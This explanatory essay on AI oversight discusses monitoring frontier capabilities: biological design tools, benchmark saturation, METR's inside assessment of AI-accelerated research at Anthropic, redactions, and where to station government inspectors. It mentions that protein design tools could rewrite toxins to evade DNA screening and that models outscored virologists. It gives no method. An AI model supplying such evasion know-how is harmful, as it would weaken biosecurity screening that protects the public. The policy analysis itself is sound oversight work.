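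There is already some evidence of this danger. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used a genome model called Evo to design working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses are harmless to people, and the researchers had kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data. In the same year, a team led by Microsoft reported that protein design tools could rewrite known toxins so that DNA manufacturers' screening software often failed to recognise them. The team worked with the manufacturers on a fix before publishing.

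President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a compute threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. ESM3, a protein design model from 2024, would have exceeded it with about 10²⁴ operations, but AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below it by a factor of 33. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

General models are a different kind of danger, because they can help people who lack a biologist's training. In 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and its partners tested models on practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists answered 22% of questions in their own specialities correctly, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. This shows that a general model can have expert knowledge of a dangerous field even if nobody built it for that purpose. A novice might still be unable to complete the laboratory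 work, which also depends on equipment and practice.

General models and specialized biological tools may be most dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a very capable AI agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Either system might not be alarming alone, but the agent could use the weaker model as a tool. An outsider could similarly connect an agent to a published design program. Evaluators should therefore test general models with the best biological tools attached, and repeat the tests when a much better tool appears.

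### Why public scores come late

Public benchmarks are the easiest thing to monitor. They work well after a model is released, but by then the company may have been using it for months. Mathematicians could not have learned about OpenAI's unreleased model from any public ranking before its manuscripts appeared.

Even an early test can mislead. Epoch AI found that some people had judged Mythos Preview by an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, so those tests could not measure the gap between them.

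The same problem affects tests of general ability. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on what the model could do. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded from tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

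An evaluator can avoid some of this delay by studying a company from inside. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and whether AI was the reason. Its staff saw data on unreleased models, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowers the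 estimate to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller on messier work.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how quickly researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Their rate of improvement must rise by a factor of

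k = 2 + (old growth from compute ÷ old growth from algorithms)

If the two used to contribute equally, k is 3. Better algorithms require both researchers' time and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments follows its previous trend, tripling the rate takes nine times (3²) as much work from researchers. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for k, which gives four to nine times, and suggests about ten once she allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The calculation is very rough, but it suggests that a regulator could notice a change in how a company works before the change fully shows up in the models.

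Public data gave a much weaker signal. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single step up at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could disclose the removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. Cotra notes that the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.

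Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a safety report that helped rivals work faster would defeat its purpose. But without the full version, readers can't check METR's most important judgement. A government agency with security-cleared staff could read the full version without publishing it. California has not set up such a review. Its law SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

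Inside access did expose one problem. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the figure just below two and added that the true one might plausibly be higher. METR told readers that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

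METR's work also has limits as a model for regulation. Anthropic invited METR and chose what METR could see. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, which helps its independence. However, a company doing something alarming does not have to invite an assessor.

### Large laboratories or newcomers?

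Large companies took part in 15 of the 21 advances in the comparison table. The other six came from AlexNet's team in Toronto, the programmers behind Monte Carlo tree search, Stockfish's volunteers, university groups working on proteins and poker, and the start-up Axiom. Monitoring only large companies would have missed these six, including AlexNet, which did more to change AI as a whole than most of the other advances in the table.

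However, regulators should care more about advances that could do harm, and the case for focusing on the largest laboratories has become stronger for those advances. A good Go program in 2017 could not be used to hack a bank, but general models can now become dangerous in several fields at once, as Mythos Preview and the virology results suggest. Only a few companies can train the best general models, and these companies also have the most important information that outsiders cannot see.

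Monitoring large laboratories also gives early warning about other developers. Open-weight models follow the leading models within months, so a dangerous ability that an evaluator finds inside a large laboratory may soon be available to people no regulator has heard of. The evaluator can use those months to warn software companies or DNA manufacturers. Early access to the leading models is therefore much more valuable than a perfect list of newcomers, which would be out of date in weeks.

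This approach is weakest in biology, where a small group could publish a powerful tool without going through a large laboratory first. There, a regulator can keep a list of dangerous abilities and test any new tool that might have one, whoever made it. This is feasible because researchers usually announce their tools, and few tools do anything alarming. It would not catch a group that kept its work secret.

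| What to watch | Best use | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Identifying who is about to train a very large general model | Small specialised systems and efficient small models |
| Companies | Inspecting unreleased models and the speed of research | University groups, volunteers and little-known start-ups |
| Specialised tools | Catching dangerous biological programs from any source | General models that gain the same abilities |
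| Public scores | Checking new open-weight models and unfamiliar developers | Unreleased models and abilities without a good test |

With ten inspectors, a government might reasonably put seven or eight inside the largest laboratories and have the rest test new biological tools and strong open-weight models. The exact split is a guess. The government could improve it by recording every dangerous ability it finds and which of the four watches would have caught it first. If most of the unexpected abilities start coming from small developers, the government should move inspectors out of the large laboratories.
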